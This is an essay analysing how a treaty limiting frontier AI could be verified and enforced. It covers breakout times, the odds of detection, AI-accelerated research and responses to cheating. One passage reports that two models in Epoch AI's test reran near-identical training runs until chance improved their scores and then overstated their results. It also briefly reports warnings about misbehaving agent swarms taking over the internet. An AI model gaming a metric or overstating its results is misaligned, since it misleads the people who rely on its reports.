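An AI agreement would have no equivalent of the significant quantity. Experts can dispute the 8-kilogram figure (the Nagasaki bomb contained about six), but physics keeps the answer within a narrow range. Nobody knows how much compute a decisive AI system would take, and the amount falls as methods improve. A model's loss is not a reliable measure either. According to Mowshowitz, when OpenAI published its loss curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it.

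A state can also copy a trained AI model, which it cannot do with plutonium. An air strike on a plutonium store could set a weapons programme back by years. But once a training run ends, the state can send the weights to other sites, and destroying the original data centre no longer removes the capability. Daley writes that a regime that detects a run only after this point provides "information, not a warning". Countermeasures therefore need to take effect before training ends, which may be well before the state uses the system.

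### Three breaches with different clocks

A state could break an AI limit with one large secret training run, with years of secret research, or by having AI systems improve their successors. Each route gives other states a different amount of time to respond.

Breakout time for a training run begins when the state diverts its first chips. It then has to build a site, supply it with power and get the machines working, any of which might attract attention. Breakout could take a year or more even if the training takes a month. But a state that hid its chips and prepared a site before signing would already have done most of this work when the agreement took effect.

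Secret research could go on for years with little physical trace, because most new methods have needed few chips. The research doesn't produce a dangerous system by itself, but it shortens the later training run. A state might spend three years on research that nobody notices and then complete the run in six weeks. Its rivals would have more than three years to discover the breach, but satellites and chip registers would be useful only at the end. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* lists 28 ways to check a ban on research, including some meant to expose covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of benefits and drawbacks, not by how soon each would reveal a breach.

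If AI systems do the research, progress may start slowly and then accelerate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a leading developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. The developer therefore needs about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. Inspectors who found such a project after a year would see it was less than halfway to its goal, and might not realise it had only six months to go.

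Gan's numbers are illustrative, but they are more conservative than some predictions. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, expects self-improvement to compress innovation from months to "literally seconds", but ignores the limits of hardware. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes about a month, no matter how capable its designer is.

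### The odds of finishing unseen

Inspectors can't guarantee that they will find a hidden project by a particular date. If they have the same chance q of finding it each month, the probability that it stays hidden for n months is

(1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance of detection each month | Hidden for 6 months | Hidden for 12 months | Hidden for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
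| 20% | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |

If governments have a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden AI project, a cheater that needs six months will probably finish undetected, but one that needs two years probably won't. The 10% figure is only an example, because nobody has measured how likely governments are to find such a project.

The cheater doesn't have to stay hidden until the end. If breakout takes B months and countermeasures take r months to work, discovery in the last r months comes too late. The cheater's chance of success is therefore

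(1 − q)^(B − r)

If a cheater needs 12 months to reach a decisive capability and inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting the cheating each month, the cheater succeeds 39% of the time when the response takes three months and 53% of the time when it takes six. If the response takes as long as the cheater needs, even immediate detection doesn't help. To keep the cheater's chance of success down to 10% with a three-month response, inspectors would need a 23% chance of detection each month if the cheater needs 12 months, and 54% if the cheater needs six.

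The formula assumes that inspectors have the same chance of finding a project each month, however long it has stayed hidden, which may be too optimistic. Suppose half of all hidden projects can never be found, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding each of the others every month. The average chance of finding a project in the first month is still 10%, but a project now has about a 50% chance of staying hidden for two years, instead of 8%. A government that has searched for a year and found nothing can't assume it still has a 10% chance each month of finding a remaining project.

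The chance of detection may also change as the project advances. Builders and delivery drivers could reveal it early, while a finished site might attract less attention. But intelligence agencies can combine clues from different months, so they could still discover a project they missed in its first year.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI doubles the pace of development, a two-year project takes one year. If the chance of detection is 10% each month, the cheater's chance of finishing undetected rises from 8% to 28%. Researchers disagreed in late 2026 about whether AI had already sped up development this much.

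The most dramatic figure comes from Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen roughly seven times faster since February 2026. The loss, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase, fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If gw is right that OpenAI was applying two years of delayed human research at once, AI need not have caused the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests the change may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and that the figures may not account for a change in how the models split text into tokens.

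Broader indexes of capability don't show the same break. METR's researchers suggested in a note of 5 December that this might be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presented this as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

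METR has better evidence about Anthropic, where a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

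Another blogger, nostalgebraist, offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress on a public capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic may just have received the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, progress need not keep accelerating.

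Benchmark results also conflict. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a faster trend, but that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company might need more help from AI just to keep its old pace. IFP points out that even full automation of AI research might only continue the existing trend.

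*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to improve on a strong existing method. It then compared the results with those of a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older ideas. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then overstated their results.

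Newer models that probably knew of the paper did better but still fell short, which suggests that carrying out the idea was hard, as well as thinking of it. But Owen and Bye also write that progress has been exceptionally fast. The test covered a single invention, and models can do better on other kinds of research. IFP describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in about the time two human researchers took to improve it by 23%.

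Forecasts vary just as widely. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, and that a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99% of it by 2032. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra says most researchers outside the companies have projected a much later date.

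AI seems to be speeding up research somewhat at the leading companies, but the evidence doesn't establish that AI could run a research programme alone. Breakout time is also hard to estimate. Even METR, which had far more access than a rival's intelligence agency would have, would not have been surprised by an acceleration factor near 1.3 or 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A government that waited for clear proof of acceleration before tightening inspections might get it too late.

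### What a small hidden project could use

The leading companies combine AI researchers with far more computing power than a covert project would have. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Whether the speed-up seen at leading companies would carry over to such a site depends partly on how much research relies on experiments.

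Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

pace of improvement in methods = √labour × √compute for experiments

Because of the square roots, AI must speed up Anthropic's researchers by much more than it speeds up the company's progress. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through better methods now takes about a tenfold increase in the speed of research labour, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each day that passed.

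Suppose a covert project has 1% of a leading company's chips. If it has as much labour as the company, its methods improve at a tenth of the company's pace. But AI systems that do research also need chips, and if the project has only 1% of the labour too, its pace falls to a hundredth. A cheater could avoid the larger slowdown by running these systems on declared chips, disguising their work as ordinary customer use, and hiding only the experiments. An agreement that monitors training but not the everyday use of AI would leave this option open.

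Epoch AI's test is less reassuring about a hidden site than it might seem. A site with 10,000 similar chips could provide 3,000 hours of chip time in 18 minutes, so it could make about 2,400 attempts of that size each month. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the cheater would have about two useful ideas a month. It would still need skilled people or better models to pick those ideas out from results that the models had exaggerated.

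Some methods also help a small project less than a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers who measure progress while training runs are growing will therefore overestimate what new methods can achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

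Davidson thinks this matters little at leading companies, because they probably compare methods every few months, before their training runs have grown much. In another invented example, the correction reduces a yearly efficiency gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold. The loss could be greater for a covert project that borrowed methods developed for runs 100 times the size of its own.

Better data may help a small project more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using public methods and data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A cheater could download the public data without revealing anything about its plans. The largest of these training runs would take 10,000 H100s less than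 three seconds, so a hidden site would have more than enough compute to benefit from these gains.

### How close a cheater starts

A cheater needs less time if the agreement lets it keep AI that is already close to the forbidden capability. Gan's model can illustrate how much less. On its scale, 0 is AI that automates machine learning engineering, and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a covert project starts at level F and its computing power stays constant, the number of months it needs to reach 1 is

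(10^(−F) − 0.1) / (0.0284 × √c)

where c is the project's research compute as a share of what the leading developer uses at the beginning of the scenario. The table adds the chance of staying hidden if inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the project each month.

| Highest level the agreement allows | Time with 10% of the leader's compute | Chance of finishing unseen | Time with 1% | Chance of finishing unseen |
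|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | almost none | 26 years | almost none |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 8% | 6 years | almost none |
| 0.75 | 9 months | 40% | 27 months | 6% |
| 0.9 | 3 months | 74% | 9 months | 38% |

Against equally good inspectors, a cheater with 10% of the leader's compute has an 8% chance of finishing unseen if the limit is at 0.5 and a 74% chance if it is at 0.9. The exact times depend on Gan's assumptions, including that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. By Cotra's formula, the cheater would take roughly three to ten times as long if it also had to run all its AI researchers on hidden chips.

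The date of an agreement matters for the same reason. A limit signed today can stop developers from releasing stronger models, but they will still know how to build the ones they have. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That may not be a decisive capability in the military sense, but if the warning is right, leading developers would be less than a year from something very dangerous when an agreement signed now took effect. Aschenbrenner expects governments to want a treaty only once they believe in AI's power, and by then developers may be even closer to such a capability.

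Breakout time can also shrink after the agreement starts. In Gan's main example, a follower begins six months behind a leader that has stopped. It needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it got 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances and has less to learn as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while both sides comply, so a follower that began to cheat two years into the pause would catch up in 5.74 months.

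As the time needed to catch up shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties once catching up takes less than 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these periods. Gan finds that joint safety research would help, because it makes cooperation more valuable and a breach less tempting. Freezing the supply of new chips would also slow the fall in catch-up time, though better methods could continue to shorten it.

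A cheater catches up sooner when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two states have equally capable AI, the cheater moves ahead as soon as it makes progress. The agreement can then hold only if the cheater has to get far enough ahead before its lead becomes decisive.

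## What a cheater gains before others respond

A cheater needs a larger lead for some purposes than for others. A state with a temporary lead has the best AI system for some months, and perhaps sells better software, before others catch up. The lead is usable if the state can turn it into military or economic power before then, for example by breaking into a rival's military networks. With a permanent monopoly, the state could stop anyone else from ever catching up. A compliant party could tolerate a temporary lead and might recover from a usable one, but it could not undo a permanent monopoly.

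### Whether a lead could become permanent

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. To make the monopoly permanent, the United States would probably have had to attack the Soviet Union, a recent ally, and it was unwilling to do that.

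A lead in AI might be different, because automated AI research could keep widening it. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that chips and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude, and that the leader could disrupt rival projects while building up its industry and developing new weapons. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that the winner's monopoly could last almost indefinitely, and that each state would therefore rather launch an unsafe system than let its rival deploy one first.

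Even if the lead kept widening, the leader would have to turn it into weapons and be willing to use them against rivals that may have nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A state that planned to destroy a rival's whole arsenal in one strike could not test its plan in the real world. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, isolate its computers from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. China had about 600 warheads in early 2025, so a strike that disabled 95% of them would leave 30.

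A cheater also needs time to put a new capability to use. An AI system might design a missile defence in a week, but the state would still have to build factories and interceptors on a scale that satellites could see. Software takes less time to deploy. A hacking system could attack banks and power grids soon after its training ended, and a system that does research could improve the state's next model without other states knowing.

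Cheating could plausibly produce a usable lead within months, but a permanent monopoly over a nuclear-armed rival would probably take much longer. Someone who expects AI far beyond human ability could reply that Fearon can list only obstacles humans know about. Nobody can refute this reply in advance, but it doesn't show that a cheater would succeed.

### Restarting idle chips

Suppose that a cheater runs 50,000 hidden chips for a year while the compliant party leaves 5 million idle but intact. If the compliant party then restarts its chips, the time it needs to match the cheater's raw compute is

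days to match = days of cheating × hidden chips ÷ restarted chips

This comes to 365 × 50,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 3.65 days. If the hidden chips were H100s running at 40% of full speed, they would still perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than nine times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5.

Matching a cheater's compute is much easier than matching the resulting system. Researchers use the results of one experiment to choose the next. If the cheater had run 12 rounds of experiments, and each round took at least two weeks however many chips were available, the compliant party would need at least 24 weeks to repeat them. It might save time by trying many ideas at once or stealing the cheater's results. But its developers could not easily spread a single training run over 5 million chips in different places, and they might have to rehire engineers who had moved to other work.

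The cheater may also have found better methods during the year. If its methods get ten times as much out of each operation, the compliant party needs ten times as long.

| Cheater's advantage in methods | Time for 5 million chips to match the year's work |
|---|---|
| None | 3.65 days |
| 10-fold | 5 weeks |
| 100-fold | 1 year |
| 1,000-fold | 10 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that methods have recently improved tenfold a year, so a compliant party that had stopped its own research might need about five weeks of computing to catch up. A cheater with self-improving AI might gain a hundredfold advantage or more, and would keep improving while the other side caught up. The threat of a restart is therefore much stronger against a cheater that progresses at the recent pace than against one whose AI has taken over the research.

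To restart, the compliant party also needs chips. MIRI's draft agreement would let states keep their chips and use them for existing AI services under supervision. But a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and during that time hand over its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A state that followed these rules could not restart at all. Scher and colleagues chose these rules because they believe superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it, so they would rather stop a cheater than help its victim catch up.

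Scher and colleagues also mention stricter options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. A cheater could use its switch to disable its victim's chips while its own hidden ones kept running. Destroying all AI chips would create a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states also dismantled the chip industry, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. That delay would protect the parties against a state that started from nothing, but if a state had hidden 50,000 chips, its rivals would be unable to restart in response.

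### Iklé's question

A restart helps only if a government decides to order it. Fred Iklé raised this problem before most modern arms treaties existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he examined four possible consequences for a state caught cheating: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. In his 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", he argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response.

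Iklé thought a government wronged by a violation might knowingly let it pass because other policies seemed more important than punishing a past breach. He expected the public to forget soon, and people who feared nuclear war to resist any military response. Britain had behaved in much this way over German rearmament. A government that caught a rival breaking an AI limit might likewise want to protect a trade deal or an intelligence source, or to avoid the race it had signed the agreement to prevent.

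Iklé also doubted that restoring the military balance would deter anyone, because a cheater would gain if it went undetected and be no worse off than before the agreement if it was caught. He summed up the cheater's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". This is too pessimistic if the cheater benefits from the agreement, because it would lose those benefits when the agreement collapsed. But that loss may be small compared with a chance of dominance. Iklé therefore wanted injured states to be ready to do more than restore the balance, which meant spending more on defence and risking greater military competition.

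Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, found that governments had many more ways to respond, including specialised treaty bodies and international sanctions, but had rarely restored compliance without a change of regime. States also had little interest in punishing breaches that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern countries cared little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries cared little about Iraq's. More countries might respond to a breach of an AI limit if they believed that a dangerous AI system anywhere threatened them all.

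### Leaving the agreement and resuming

A government could announce its withdrawal within a day of deciding, but would probably need months to train a competitive system. The threat to withdraw is fairly credible because a state can carry it out on its own territory, and its AI companies would probably welcome withdrawal. It is less credible if the government thinks a race could end in human extinction. If a government withdrew over a false alarm, both sides would lose the agreement and might struggle to negotiate another, but neither would have attacked the other.

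The compliant party could also resume training in part, using only as many chips as it believed the cheater was using and stopping once the dispute was settled. That would limit the damage from a false alarm, but it might not be enough if the cheater had better methods or more chips than others knew.

### Sanctions and chip denial

Governments often use sanctions, so the threat is believable, but sanctions work slowly. Iklé expected them to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he thought governments would struggle to keep them up. UN sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 did not stop its programme.

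Refusing to sell a cheater new chips would not affect the chips it already had. The refusal would matter more if the breach lasted for years, because chips wear out. It would also have to work better than current export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute and 13 times the hidden stock in the restart example. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) argues that controls have slowed China's chip industry but that older chipmaking equipment is helping it narrow the gap.

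Chip denial also works mainly against China. If the United States cheated, China could not cut off the American supply of advanced chips, though it could restrict exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025. Sanctions imposed by mistake would hurt businesses in both countries, but governments could lift them, and sanctions are less likely than an attack to start a war.

### Sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that endangered its survival. A state might first secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, attack data centres or power supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing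 that capable states would not stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

Sabotage prepared in advance could take effect within days, but the effect might not last. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that if a model were corrupted, developers could restore a saved copy and continue. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The paper's author had seen war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. A delay could still give a compliant party that was restarting its own chips more time to catch up.

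Hidden projects are harder to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can disable them. A government might learn from an informant that a rival was cheating, but not where. It could then attack only declared data centres or unrelated targets, which would punish the rival but leave the forbidden project running.

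The threat may also lack credibility. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, Delaney sees a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are personal judgements about an open American race rather than a secret breach, but they give a state some reason not to rely on sabotage alone.

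One reason for doubt is that AI improves gradually, so a rival could advance in steps too small to justify a war, and there may be no obvious moment to attack. A treaty would help by setting a clear limit. MIRI's draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That is much clearer than a limit on "dangerous AI research", and a state could exceed it long before it had a dangerous system. Supporters of sabotage and supporters of a treaty therefore have less to disagree about than they might think.

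A secret cyberattack launched because of a false alarm might go unnoticed or unanswered, but explosions at a data centre would probably provoke a response, particularly if the site also served the military or the power grid.

### Military force

MIRI's draft goes further and authorises "Protective Actions", which include seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state could act on credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence, but except in an emergency it would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had gone. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack or treat it as aggression.

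An airstrike could destroy a known site within hours, though it would achieve much less if the cheater had already copied a finished model elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States has never bombed weapons sites in China or Russia, and a threat to bomb either country over a suspected data centre would be hard to believe. MIRI argues that leaders who thought superintelligence would kill everyone would take that risk. That may be right, but few leaders seem to hold that belief today.

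The promise not to retaliate is the draft's weakest protection against war. The attacker is relying on a promise from a state that has just broken another or, if the accusation is false, expecting an innocent country to accept the bombing of its data centres. The draft provides for a review only after the attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume on the AI race, warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI. They might therefore attack to prevent a disarming strike that Fearon thinks impossible.

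### How sure a government has to be

A government has to weigh the cost of a response against the harm it might prevent. Let L be the loss from letting a real breach continue, W the cost of responding, and s the chance that the response would stop the breach. Responding is worthwhile if the probability that the breach is real is greater than

W / (s × L)

The figures below are invented, with L set at 100.

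| Response | Cost | Chance it works | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming training | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Covert sabotage | 15 | 50% | 30% |
| Airstrike on a state without nuclear weapons | 40 | 80% | 50% |
| Airstrike on a nuclear-armed state | 90 | 80% | Never worthwhile |

Detection time is therefore shorter for a government whose response would do little harm. A government that could only bomb its rival might wait a year for proof, while one that could quietly resume training might act on the first serious clue. If the race itself were very dangerous, the harm from resuming would be greater than 5, and the government would need more confidence before doing so.

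### What happens if a state refuses to sign

A state that rejects a limit still has to face its rival's AI. Suppose the United States has 5 million chips and China has 500,000, and China fears the United States would secretly keep training on 50,000. If China refuses to sign, the United States can train on all 5 million. Those chips could do a year of the hidden project's computing in less than four days. China could also use its own chips and learn from the products that American companies released, but it would probably remain behind.

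The comparison is less favourable to a limit for the United States, which would probably stay ahead of China in an open race but could fall behind if China successfully breached the limit. The leading state therefore has more to lose from being cheated, which may help explain why the objection is so popular in Washington.

An open race is also dangerous for the leader. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more powerful. Sarah Kreps replies in effect that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. But competitors have reasons to keep their work secret, so a race may be fast without being transparent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that both deterrence by sabotage and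 an open race make nuclear escalation more likely, but does not settle which is worse.

A government could roughly compare the risks of signing and refusing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its rival would cheat, and a 39% chance that a cheater would succeed before countermeasures worked (the earlier figure for a 12-month breakout and a three-month response). Signing then carries about a 20% risk of disaster. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. If an open race carries that risk, and a 15% chance that the rival wins if there is no extinction, refusing carries a 23.5% risk of disaster.

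By these numbers the government should sign. If it thought its rival had only a 5% chance of winning the race, refusing would carry a 14.5% risk and would look better than signing. The calculation treats defeat and extinction as equally bad, so a government that would rather be defeated than see humanity die out has more reason to sign.

### Terms that reduce the cheater's gain

Even if negotiators can't make cheating easier to detect, they can make it less rewarding, for example by letting each party keep a reserve of chips that it could switch to training after a breach. To do in 30 days what 50,000 hidden chips do in a year, a state would need a reserve of about 608,000 chips. If the cheater's methods were ten times as efficient, the state would need about 6 million, which is more than the compliant party has in the restart example. The parties would also need to keep trained staff and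 up-to-date software, and perhaps practise a restart without carrying out a forbidden run.

A reserve of chips would make cheating less rewarding, as the thousands of remaining warheads did in the nuclear cuts Aschenbrenner describes. But a state could also use its reserve to break the agreement openly. MIRI's draft would allow a cap on chip production to prevent states from building up reserves. Reserves are safest if they are similar in size, because then neither side gains much by restarting first. That would be hard to negotiate when one side has ten times as many chips.

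Staged cuts keep the gain small at first. If each side starts with 5 million chips for training, a cheater that hides another 50,000 has only 1 percent more than the other side.

| Chips each side may use for training | What 50,000 hidden chips add |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2% |
| 500,000 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 100% |
| None | The only training under way |

Staged cuts follow Jervis's advice to split one large transaction into small ones, and the parties could wait for inspection to improve before each deeper cut. MIRI's draft comes with a possible sequence. The United States and China would first declare limits on how they use AI, then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. Before the full agreement took effect, they would also test ways to check how chips are used. But AI would keep improving during the early stages,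 so a later cheater would have less far to go.

To address Iklé's worry that governments will hesitate, the parties could agree in advance on what counts as a breach and what the other side may then do. MIRI's draft already gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and requires it to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But that decision would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

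Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. Any participant could report a serious breach to the council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

An AI agreement could work the same way, with a partial restart in place of sanctions. If a state refused to open a suspected site by the deadline, its rival could train on an agreed number of reserve chips until inspectors got in. The rival would not need permission or proof of a breach, and an innocent state could end the restart by opening the site.
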